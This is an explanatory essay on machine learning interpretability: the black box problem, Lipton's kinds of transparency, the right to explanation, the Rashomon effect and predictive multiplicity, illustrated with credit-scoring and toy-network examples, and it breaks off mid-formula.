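# The black box problem in machine learning: trust, causality, transferability and the right to explanation

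## What the black box problem is

In machine learning, the black box problem is the difficulty of explaining, in terms a person can follow, why a model gives the answers it gives. A model's makers may be able to confirm that it predicts very well, and can often read every number inside it, but still be unable to explain why it approved one loan applicant and rejected another. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models, so regulators and the people affected ask for explanations, though they do not all want the same thing. Two papers from June 2016 established a framework for distinguishing these demands. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked what researchers mean when they call a model "interpretable". Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, asked what a new European law would require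 of anyone who lets a model make decisions about people.

### From a written rule to a learned model

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed two payments in the past year or whose debts exceed 40 percent of income. Anybody can read that rule, and a refused applicant can check whether the lender applied it correctly. The trouble is that it's crude. Rigid rules, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), miss circumstances that would have shown whether a particular applicant could repay. (FinRegLab is an American nonprofit that studies financial technology.)

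So the lender replaces the rule with a learned model. It starts from records of past loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower at the time of application, which engineers call features, and the outcome: the borrower repaid or defaulted. Typical features are payment history, the share of available credit already in use, and the length of the credit history. The lender then picks a general form for the model. A traditional choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default:

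p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the features, and b and the w's are the parameters, the numerical settings of the model. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender can then enter a new applicant's features, get a prediction, say a 2 percent chance of default, and turn it into a decision with a cut-off, such as approving everyone at 3 percent or below.

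The model's accuracy on the loans used to train it (training accuracy) is a poor guide to how good it is, because a flexible enough model can fit chance patterns in those records. The lender therefore sets some loans aside and measures the model's accuracy on them (test accuracy). Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, trained models on 211,237 real American loans and tested them on another 107,789. They counted a loan as a default if it ended in bankruptcy, repossession or another serious failure to pay within 12 months.

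Only about 2.3 percent of the test loans defaulted, so a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right almost 98 percent of the time but useless. Zhao and Cochran therefore used the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Logistic regression on credit bureau data scored 0.865. XGBoost, a newer method that adds together the outputs of many decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions), scored 0.883. A lender has good reason to want even this small gain, because in a simulation of a cautious lender it raised the approval rate from 65.2 to 67.7 percent while cutting approvals of people who went on to default by at least 9 percent.

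It also has 1,414 trees, each up to seven questions deep. To work through one application by hand, the clerk might have to answer nearly 10,000 questions and then add up 1,414 numbers. The clerk would get the same probability as the computer, but would probably not understand any better why the application received it.

### Two things people ask of a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings the observer cannot see or does not understand. Lipton used the phrase in roughly this sense in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), published on the website KDnuggets, to describe models where we see what goes in and what comes out but cannot reason about what happened in between. Whether a system is a black box depends on the observer. A lender's model may be a black box to an applicant because the lender keeps it private, and to the lender's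 own engineers because it is too complex to understand, even though they can see every decision tree in it.

A learned model need not be a black box. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, released data on home-equity credit lines for a public competition. The set has 10,459 cases and 23 features, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), and the task was to predict whether a customer would fall more than 90 days behind within two years. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, report that an IBM entry consisting of two rules with three conditions each was right 72 percent of the time, while the best model of any kind reached about 74 percent. That is a small loss of accuracy for a model short enough to read in full. Zhao and Cochran's results suggest that the loss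 may be larger with hundreds of thousands of loans and far more features.

Lipton distinguishes two questions that people often confuse when a model is too big to fit on an index card. The first is "how does the model work?" A model is transparent if a person can answer this, either by following the whole model or by reading only its parts. The second is "what else can the model tell me?" Post-hoc explanations answer this with information produced after a decision, which may not show the mechanism behind it. For the refused loan applicant, this could be a list of the features that counted most against the application, or a few past borrowers whom the model treats as similar. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes ways to get such information without examining the model's internals, for instance by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes.

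American law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal, so lenders have had to choose how to make their models explainable. FinRegLab reports that some restrict the model's structure so that people can understand it directly, while others combine looser restrictions with post-hoc explanation tools.

The distinction also rebuts a common argument, that models ought to explain themselves because human decision-makers can. Human brains are black boxes too, as Lipton points out. When a loan officer gives reasons for a decision, those reasons are a post-hoc explanation, and the process that produced them may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Someone who would accept the loan officer's reasons is therefore not asking for transparency. They may still have grounds to object if the reasons are false, which can happen with both people and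 post-hoc tools.

### June 2016

Lipton presented the paper in New York on June 23, 2016, at a workshop on human interpretability attached to ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. According to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), the invited speakers included Rich Caruana, who had been building readable models for hospitals. The workshop responded to the spread of learned models into medicine, criminal justice and finance. Courts were already using predictions of reoffending to help decide whom to detain. Much of the excitement came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of parameters. Goodman and Flaxman wondered what hope there was of explaining the weights in such a network.

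The credit industry was slower to adopt black box models than the headlines suggested. Lipton noted that FICO trained its scores with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. AI use in finance has since grown considerably. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 percent of firms reported using some kind of AI, up from 58 percent two years earlier. But nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, as Finextra reported in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

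Legal pressure came from the European Union, which adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. The regulation, due to apply from 2018, restricted automated decisions about individuals. Goodman and Flaxman warned computer scientists that these restrictions could affect credit and insurance assessments, online advertising and recommendation systems, and argued that the law would in effect create a "right to explanation". Lawyers have disagreed about that reading ever since. Goodman and Flaxman also proposed that an explanation should at least relate the input features to the predictions, so that one could tell which features matter most, or whether a minority applicant is less likely to be recommended for a loan.

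### Why a good score does not settle the matter

Lipton's more lasting contribution is an account of why people want explanations. Computing a test score requires only the model's predictions and the true outcomes, so even an opaque model can be scored. If that score captured everything people cared about, they would have no reason to want an explanation as well. They do want one, so the score must leave something out. Lipton describes "a mismatch between the formal objectives of supervised learning" (training on examples with known outcomes) and the consequences that matter once the model is in use.

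In the paper's example, a company wants a hiring algorithm whose choices are productive, ethical and legal. It can measure productivity, at least roughly, and train a model to predict it. It has no such measure of ethics or legality, so it can't optimise them directly. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* asks how you would write a function that measures ethics. Anyone who could write one might add it to the training objective and consider the problem solved. When people can't, they fall back on explanations, hoping that a human who sees the grounds for a decision will recognise a bad one.

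The lender's model scored 0.883 for how well it ranks people who received loans by their risk of default within a year. The lender also has to obey discrimination law and survive the next recession, which the score does not measure. The score also excludes people whom every lender turned away, because Zhao and Cochran had no repayment records for them.

Holding back test data does not fix this, because the test data usually share the quirks of the training data. In a hypothetical example from the 2018 version, the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball would do well on the held-out photographs too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, involving popular datasets for testing whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another.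 Models could often get the right answer from only one of the two sentences, even though their scores looked like evidence of reasoning about both. Researchers tended to find such shortcuts by hand, through luck or a hunch.

That case usefully extends Lipton's diagnosis, because the people who built the language datasets didn't know there was anything more to write down, whereas the hiring company knows what it wants but can't write it down.

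The diagnosis is hard to prove wrong, because any wish for an explanation, even a refused applicant's simple wish to know, can count as an "objective" that the score leaves out. It is more useful as a reason to ask people who want an explanation what the score is missing. Sometimes the solution is a better score rather than an explanation. Lipton allows for this, suggesting richer training objectives and performance measures where people can devise them. For example, a lender worried about recessions could start by testing its model on loans from the last one.

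### Five aims, and the case of informativeness

Lipton sorts the missing objectives into five aims. People want trust, which can mean confidence that the model will perform well, feeling comfortable with it, or willingness to let it make decisions. They want causality, in the hope that the associations in a model will point to real causes, which experiments can then test. They want transferability, so that a model trained in one set of conditions keeps working in another. They want fair and ethical decisions, with some assurance, for example, that a lender's model does not use neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. And they want informativeness, so that the model helps a human decision-maker think as well as giving an answer.

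Lipton illustrates informativeness with a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the advice might be right, but it is of little use to the student because she can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. If the adviser added that the conference favors strong experiments, the student could reply that hers had just failed.

A loan officer who is given only "8 percent risk of default" has the same problem. If the officer learns that the figure rests mostly on three missed payments, and knows that the applicant spent those three months in hospital, the officer can take that into account. This kind of explanation doesn't require seeing inside the model. Lipton mentions a diagnostic model that supports its prediction with similar past cases, which a doctor can compare with the current patient. In some projects, people train the model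 mainly to explore the data, and the predictions hardly matter.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turned this aim into something one can calculate. Take a decision with a payoff u(a, s) that depends on the action a and the true state of the world s, such as approving a loan to someone who will default. Without any information about the case, the best a decision-maker can do is choose the single action with the highest expected payoff:

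R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

With a piece of information V, the decision-maker can choose the best action for each value v that V might take, and the expected payoff becomes:

R(V) = E_v[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

The value of the information is the difference, R(V) − R₀.

Now let V contain the applicant's features and the model's prediction, and add an explanation. On their definition an explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, so it cannot contain anything about the applicant that those two did not already contain. For an ideal reasoner, then:

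R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The explanation is worth exactly nothing. If the features include everything the model received, the prediction is worth nothing either.

Explanations can still inform people, despite the proof, because people are not ideal reasoners. The ideal reasoner in the proof already knows how every combination of features relates to default. A real loan officer has not learned the patterns in 211,237 loans, just as the student has not attended her adviser's years of conferences. How much explanations help has to be measured in each setting.

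Guo and colleagues tested their method on hospital records and chest X-rays. An ideal decision-maker who used the patient's features would have an expected payoff about 25 percent higher than one who ignored them, so there was room for explanations to help. Explanations that showed a similar case carried more information on their own than explanations that scored each feature's importance, which fits Lipton's hunch about doctors. Both carried far less information than the features themselves.

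Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 measured effects from 106 experiments on people making decisions with AI assistance, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. This average can hide cases where explanations did help. It may also include tasks where little improvement was possible, which is why Guo and colleagues recommend working out the possible gain before testing any explanation on people.

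## Why learned models resist explanation

The refused applicant and the lender's engineers both face a black box, but for different reasons. In *How the machine "thinks"*, a 2016 paper that Goodman and Flaxman drew on in their own, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three such reasons. Organisations may keep their decision procedures secret. People who see a procedure may lack the technical knowledge to read it. Experts who can read it may still not understand it, because machine learning works differently from human reasoning. Training searches an enormous number of possible parameter settings for one that fits the records well, whether or not people can interpret it.

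### What publishing the code would fix

Publishing the lender's code would reveal less about its learned model than it might seem. Anyone can already download XGBoost, which contains instructions for growing trees but not the trees a particular lender ended up with. To end the secrecy, the lender would also have to publish its 1,414 trees, and companies have gone to court to protect such things as trade secrets.

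Even if the lender published everything, most applicants wouldn't be able to understand it. *What is transparency?*, part of the online course Ethics of AI, discusses a proposal, considered by legislators in some countries, that public authorities should publish the code behind their automated decisions. The course prints a sample of program code, which most readers will find hard to follow. This barrier is easier to get around than it looks, though, because one journalist or regulator can read the published model on behalf of thousands of people.

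The mismatch remains even for experts. Goodman and Flaxman linked secrecy to the GDPR's duty to tell people when and why an organisation processes their data, and technical illiteracy to its requirement for "concise, intelligible and easily accessible" communication. They named no GDPR article that addresses the mismatch, which they saw as a problem for whoever selects and designs the algorithm. A duty to disclose can force a company to hand over the information it has, but that won't include an intelligible account of why the model refused someone if nobody at the company has one.

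A learned model can be opaque even to technically skilled people who own it and have every number in it. For example, Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Some physicists there have considered using deep learning to sort the collisions faster. Others called the idea "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and discarded another.

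### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, usually after multiplying them by weights, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. Here is a network with two inputs and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The expression max(0, …) means that a unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive and passes on 0 otherwise. To give the numbers a meaning, let x₁ be 1 if a loan applicant has just moved house and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the applicant has just changed jobs. An output of 1 flags the applicant as a risk. There are only four possible applicants:

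| x₁ (moved) | x₂ (new job) | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

In the small network, the effect of moving house depends on the rest of the application. Moving raises the output from 0 to 1 for someone who has kept the same job, and lowers it from 1 to 0 for someone who has just changed jobs. The average of the two effects is zero, which would suggest that moving house doesn't matter, although it changes the result for every applicant. Logistic regression can't behave like this unless someone adds a combined feature by hand. Without one, raising a feature that has a positive weight raises the predicted probability for everybody, so the sign of the weight tells you the direction of the feature's effect.

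The network can be described simply as flagging people who have either moved or changed jobs, but not both. That rule could make sense, since someone who does both at the same time has probably relocated for work. But the rule isn't written anywhere in the weights. A reader finds it by working through every case and noticing the pattern. The reader also adds the explanation about relocation, which nothing in the arithmetic supports.

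Working through every case soon becomes impossible as features are added, because n yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ possible applicants. The FICO competition data had 23 features. If each were a yes-or-no question, there would be 8,388,608 possible applicants, and the effect of any one feature could in principle differ for each of the 4,194,304 combinations of the other 22. A trained model may be much simpler, with most features shifting the prediction in the same direction for nearly everyone, but its form doesn't guarantee this.

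Large networks have billions of parameters. A person reading one per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to get through each billion, and would not learn much. Zednik (2019) explains why in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. Engineers do not choose the parameter values themselves, and the values interact, so knowing each one separately tells you almost nothing about what the whole network will do. Networks can also represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to individual parameters, just as no single weight above represents "exactly one". When they do, researchers have to look for meaningful parts at some other level.

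Zednik also points out that the engineers' lack of control is an advantage, because training can find subtle solutions that people would not have thought of. Some of the opacity therefore comes with what makes the method useful, since the lender's staff could have written the pattern down as a rule if they had been able to find it themselves.

### Many models, one set of records

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so even reading one in full may not tell you much about the world. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories.

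In Breiman's simplest example, a statistician wants the best equation that uses five of 30 features. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman sketches three equations that might be this close. The first gives feature 12 a weight of 83.2, and the other two omit it. Feature 8 is the only one that appears in more than one equation, with weights of −0.6 and −13.2. A person could quickly read any of these equations and get a clear idea of which features matter, but that idea would depend on which equation they read.

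This happens partly because features overlap. People who pay late also tend to have debts in collection, so a model can rely on either fact and do about as well. It also happens because data leave gaps, which the small network can illustrate. Here is another one:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

The second network gives the same output as the first for all four applicants, but it measures the difference between the inputs, while the first adds them up and corrects the total. Suppose the lender starts to record how recent each change was, and an applicant who moved and changed jobs six months ago gets 0.5 for both inputs. The first network computes h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 and flags the applicant. In the second, both units give 0 and the applicant passes. The four original records don't show which network is right.

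Breiman found the same thing with real training procedures. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. With decision trees, removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training records could produce a quite different tree with nearly identical accuracy.

In the late 1970s Breiman used a decision tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and presented it to the state's judges. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer. On the way out Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree was so easy to read that the judge drew a conclusion about colleagues directly from it. But a tree grown from slightly different records might have branched differently and not separated out District N.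 The delays there would still have been in the data, but they might have seemed less important.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that statisticians can't tell which of the equally good models generated the data. An accurate explanation of one model therefore need not explain the facts. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites a study of two credit-scoring models, one influenced by gender and the other reliant on features such as income and tax history. The models made identical predictions for every case in the data, so no score computed from those predictions could distinguish them.

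A faithful account of the lender's model explains why an applicant was refused, however many rival models there are. But it may not explain why the applicant is a bad risk, because an equally good model could have led to a refusal for other reasons, or to an approval.

### How often equally good models disagree about a person

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If both make yes-or-no predictions and each is wrong in about 10 percent of cases, they disagree wherever only one is wrong. That can be anywhere from no cases, if they make the same errors, to about 20 percent, if they share none. Among ten such models, there could in theory be some disagreement on every case.

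Researchers call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) measured it in pools of models that predict whether someone will reoffend. The models in a pool had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, but for about 30 percent of the people, at least one model's prediction differed from the others.

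The 30 percent figure makes the problem look somewhat bigger than it is, because a person's prediction counts as disputed if even one model differs from the rest. Two models picked at random would disagree less often. The disputed cases also mostly had scores near the cut-off, so a court with only one model could have guessed which predictions were unreliable. The models agreed as much as they did because they made largely the same errors. But agreement in this pool may have been unusually high, since earlier studies frequently found substantial disagreement on standard datasets, including one of the best known in criminal justice.

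In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that relying on any single model leaves some patients with a prediction that depends on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices during training. An honest explanation for such a patient would have to mention the seed, because listing only symptoms would make the prediction seem better supported than it is. Even when models agree, they can all be wrong because they share the same bias. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggests measuring how much models disagree about each person, so that organisations using a system know which of its outputs to rely on. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, go further and treat such disagreement as grounds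 for overturning a decision.

One remedy is to combine the rival models. Breiman reports that averaging many small logistic regressions identified toxic chemicals more stably and significantly more accurately than using one of them. His random forests combine decision trees in a similar way, and on a letter-recognition test a forest cut the error from a single tree's 12.4 percent to 3.4 percent. But the combined model is much harder to read, and Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F.

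### Opaque to whom?

The word "opacity" can refer to the situation of the people who deal with a model, as Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, although people often talk about it as if it were a property of the model, like its number of parameters. A simple example favours the first use. An applicant who can't understand the formula for logistic regression may be able to after a statistics course, even though the formula hasn't changed.

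This fits the standard philosophical definition of opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, which run through far more steps than any human could check. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell's paper for never defining opacity, but identifies her mismatch as a variant of what Humphreys described.

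Zednik applies the definition to a bank that uses a model to assess loan risk. A teller who types in applications needs to know what kind of entry goes in the fields for income, date of birth and address, and which output to pass on. An engineer improving the model needs to know about its internal variables. A regulator has to find out whether the model complies with discrimination law. A printout of the parameters might help the engineer but not the teller, and even engineers, who already have the parameters, are often the first to ask for something better.

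On this view, calling a model a black box or demanding that it be made transparent is incomplete without saying to whom. That seems right, and it explains why a lender and an applicant can disagree about whether a model is transparent without either being mistaken. The biggest gap in the definition is what counts as "relevant". Humphreys says only that this will depend on the kind of process. Zednik suggests that an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain the output or some other element. This is sensible, but it isn't much help for a large network, since nobody knows in advance which elements those are.

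The word "all" is also a problem because, taken literally, it puts an engineer who understands everything about a model except one minor tree in the same position as someone who has never seen the model. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which is closer to how engineers experience it.

Creel's deeper objection is that a person may examine every step of a process without understanding how the steps work together. Humphreys had earlier suggested that a process would become transparent if it could be slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that one could print out a computer-aided proof with thousands of separate cases and check it line by line, but this might take longer than a lifetime, and even someone who finished might not understand the proof as a whole. Even with the four-row table above, a person can check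 every number and never notice "exactly one".

Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. Someone can have one without the others. When cosmic rays corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's data, for example, no one can find the fault by studying the rules or the code. A patient engineer can trace how every unit in a neural network responds to an image and predict the final answer, but still lacks functional transparency.

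This kind of opacity is older than deep learning and also occurs in programs written entirely by people. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists have assembled over the years from separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and so on. To make the parts work together, programmers add patches that have no basis in theory, and eventually it becomes hard to say what rules the whole program follows.

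Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, similarly argues that learned models are opaque partly because researchers don't know all the relevant elements, and partly because they lack informative higher-level descriptions of what the models do. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, makes the most direct attack on the view that opacity is relative to a person, arguing that some opacity doesn't come from the observer's limitations and would remain even if the observer improved.

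That may be too strong. Humphreys could answer that a model no human can understand is still opaque only to humans, and Zednik adds that the limits are practical ones, such as time and computing power, which better tools could ease. But Alvarado is right that opacity depends on more than the observer. The same engineer can follow a logistic regression and get lost in 1,414 decision trees. Since the engineer hasn't changed, the difference must come from the models.

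Judging from the small network, that "weight" seems to be the number of cases a person has to consider. The number grows as each feature's effect depends more on the others, unless someone finds a short description that covers every case. The description for the two-input network is "exactly one". Researchers have found no equivalent for a network with billions of parameters, and there may not be one.

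## How a whole model can be followed and its parts read

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to guarantee something about its result, such as that training won't go wrong the next time it runs.

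### Following a whole model by hand

Suppose a lender's linear model has 10,000 features. Each prediction takes 10,000 multiplications, and a clerk who needs ten seconds per multiplication would take almost 28 hours, not counting the addition. Now suppose the lender uses a single decision tree in which every path is 20 questions long. The number of leaves, the end points that hold the predictions, doubles with each question, so the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. Nobody could take in the whole tree, but each applicant follows only one path, which the clerk can trace with 20 comparisons.

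Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the length of the computation for a single prediction. The tree has only the second kind, which is enough for an applicant who wants to check a refusal but doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether any of the million leaves treats people unfairly.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a lending model that uses this difference. It rejects anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having four or more past accounts that went bad. The list could have hundreds of entries, but the lender would only have to show a rejected applicant one that applied. An approval takes longer to check, because someone has to confirm that nothing on the whole list applies. Rudin assumes that lenders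 don't need to justify approvals.

Lipton admits that a "reasonable time" for following a model is subjective, but thinks human abilities are limited enough that people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, no family of models is inherently transparent, and a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a deep tree or a long list of rules. Rudin sets a stricter limit, arguing that a model of ordinary records should often have very few terms because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

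Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested what people can actually follow. They put multiple-choice questions about 1,000 computer-generated formulas online, and 334 people answered eight each. Half the questions tested simulatability, for example by asking for the output of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. (It is about −41.) The other half tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into a percentage score and fitted a linear model to it:

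score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size counts every variable, constant and operation, and non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. The formula subtracts 0.9 points for adding one more variable with a plus sign and 8.6 points for taking the sine of an existing square root. So the number of parts is a rough guide at best, and how they combine matters more.

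The formula accounts for only about half the variation in scores, and the test formulas were too short to show how well anyone would understand one with 10,000 terms. Virgolin and colleagues also recruited mostly through universities and a mathematics forum, so ordinary loan applicants would probably do worse.

### Reading the parts one by one

The linear model with 10,000 features may still be decomposable. If the features are things like income and age, each weight seems to tell you how strongly one of them is associated with default. Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. In the paper's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

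| | Vaccinated | Of these, caught flu | Not vaccinated | Of these, caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Within each age group, vaccinated people catch flu half as often as unvaccinated people. In the whole population they catch it more often, because most vaccinated people are old, and old people here are five times as likely to catch flu as young people with the same vaccination status.

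A logistic regression trained on these 2,000 people with vaccination as its only feature gives vaccination a weight of about +0.17. Adding age as a second feature changes the weight to about −0.8. Neither model contains an error. A weight compares people who differ in one feature and are alike in the model's other features, and the first model has no other features. So even in a linear model, you can't interpret a weight without knowing what the other features are. Whether either weight reflects what the vaccine does is a causal question.

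Decomposability also fails if the reader can't understand the features. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared ways of predicting loan defaults, and one of their datasets had 2,986 features. Before training, they compressed any dataset with more than 99 features into at most 99 new ones, each a mixture of the originals. Given the mixtures, a clerk could work through a logistic regression in about a quarter of an hour, but an applicant could learn nothing about income or debt from a weight on "mixture 12". Translating the weights back into the original features would make them readable, but the clerk would then have 2,986 of them to work through.

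Additive models offer more flexibility while keeping the parts separate. They replace each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A graph of an additive model could show the risk of default falling with age until 50 and rising afterwards. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) presents the explainable boosting machine, an additive model developed at Microsoft Research, as a leading example.

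Like logistic regression, a purely additive model can't reproduce the small network from the previous section, because moving house shifts its score by the same amount whether or not the person has a new job. Explainable boosting machines can therefore include extra terms for pairs of features, but the reader then has more graphs to read.

### Whether one kind of transparency brings the others

In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) hold that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and that every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

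By Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. The logistic regression on 99 mixtures is more or less simulatable, but it is not decomposable. The small network with two units is simulatable because a reader can work out all four cases on paper, but training may fail to find it. Training usually makes small changes to the parameters that reduce the error. If the random starting values make both units' sums negative for all four applicants, both units pass on 0. No small change affects the output, so training is stuck from the start.

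The error of an ordinary linear regression, plotted against its weights, forms a single bowl. A training procedure that keeps moving downhill in suitable steps will reach the bottom from any starting point, and the bottom is a single point as long as no feature duplicates a combination of the others. This holds even for new data, which is reassuring for a company that retrains its model automatically. Lipton notes that deep learning had no such guarantee, although its training methods clearly worked. The guarantee does not mean that anyone can read the resulting model if it has 10,000 weights.

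The disagreement is partly about the term "algorithmic transparency". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it for a user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output, whereas Lipton applies it to the training procedure. In the first sense, anyone who can follow a whole model has algorithmic transparency almost by definition. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is more convincing on how models lose transparency as they grow. A small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a huge one with complicated features can only be analysed mathematically.

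This is a problem for lists that label whole families of methods as transparent. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) classify decision trees as simulatable and linear and additive models as decomposable. But to keep the trees readable, they had to limit them to a depth of six questions, which allows at most 64 leaves.

### Linear models against deep networks

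Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they stop being simulatable when they have enough features and stop being decomposable when the features are heavily processed. They often need such features to perform as well as deep networks. Lipton and co-workers found that, on clinical measurements taken over time, linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step, only by giving up decomposability. The recurrent networks could use lightly processed measurements, which are at least meaningful to a doctor.

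This shows that a model being linear guarantees very little, but not that deep networks are decomposable. Lipton's definition covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and readable inputs don't make a network's millions of parameters understandable unless researchers can find meaningful parts inside it. The two models are closer to equal on decomposability, as both fail for different reasons. Lipton also mentions that deep networks learn rich representations that people can visualise or group, but this helps with post-hoc explanation rather than transparency.

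The argument also depends on linear models needing elaborate features to perform as well as a neural network. If a readable model can match the network without them, there is no trade-off.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is the usual situation in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its makers have restricted its form to suit the field. They might allow only a few terms, or require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments increase.

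One argument against explanations is that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. Any explanation that can't replace the black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with it 90 percent of the time misleads one person in ten. This is a good objection to simplified copies of a whole model, but not to narrower statements about it. For example, "You would have been approved with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a model while leaving out nearly everything else about it.

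The practical arguments for readable models are harder to dismiss. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter each one wrongly 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves it out, which they could see in a readable model.

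Rudin's alternative fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS did. A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

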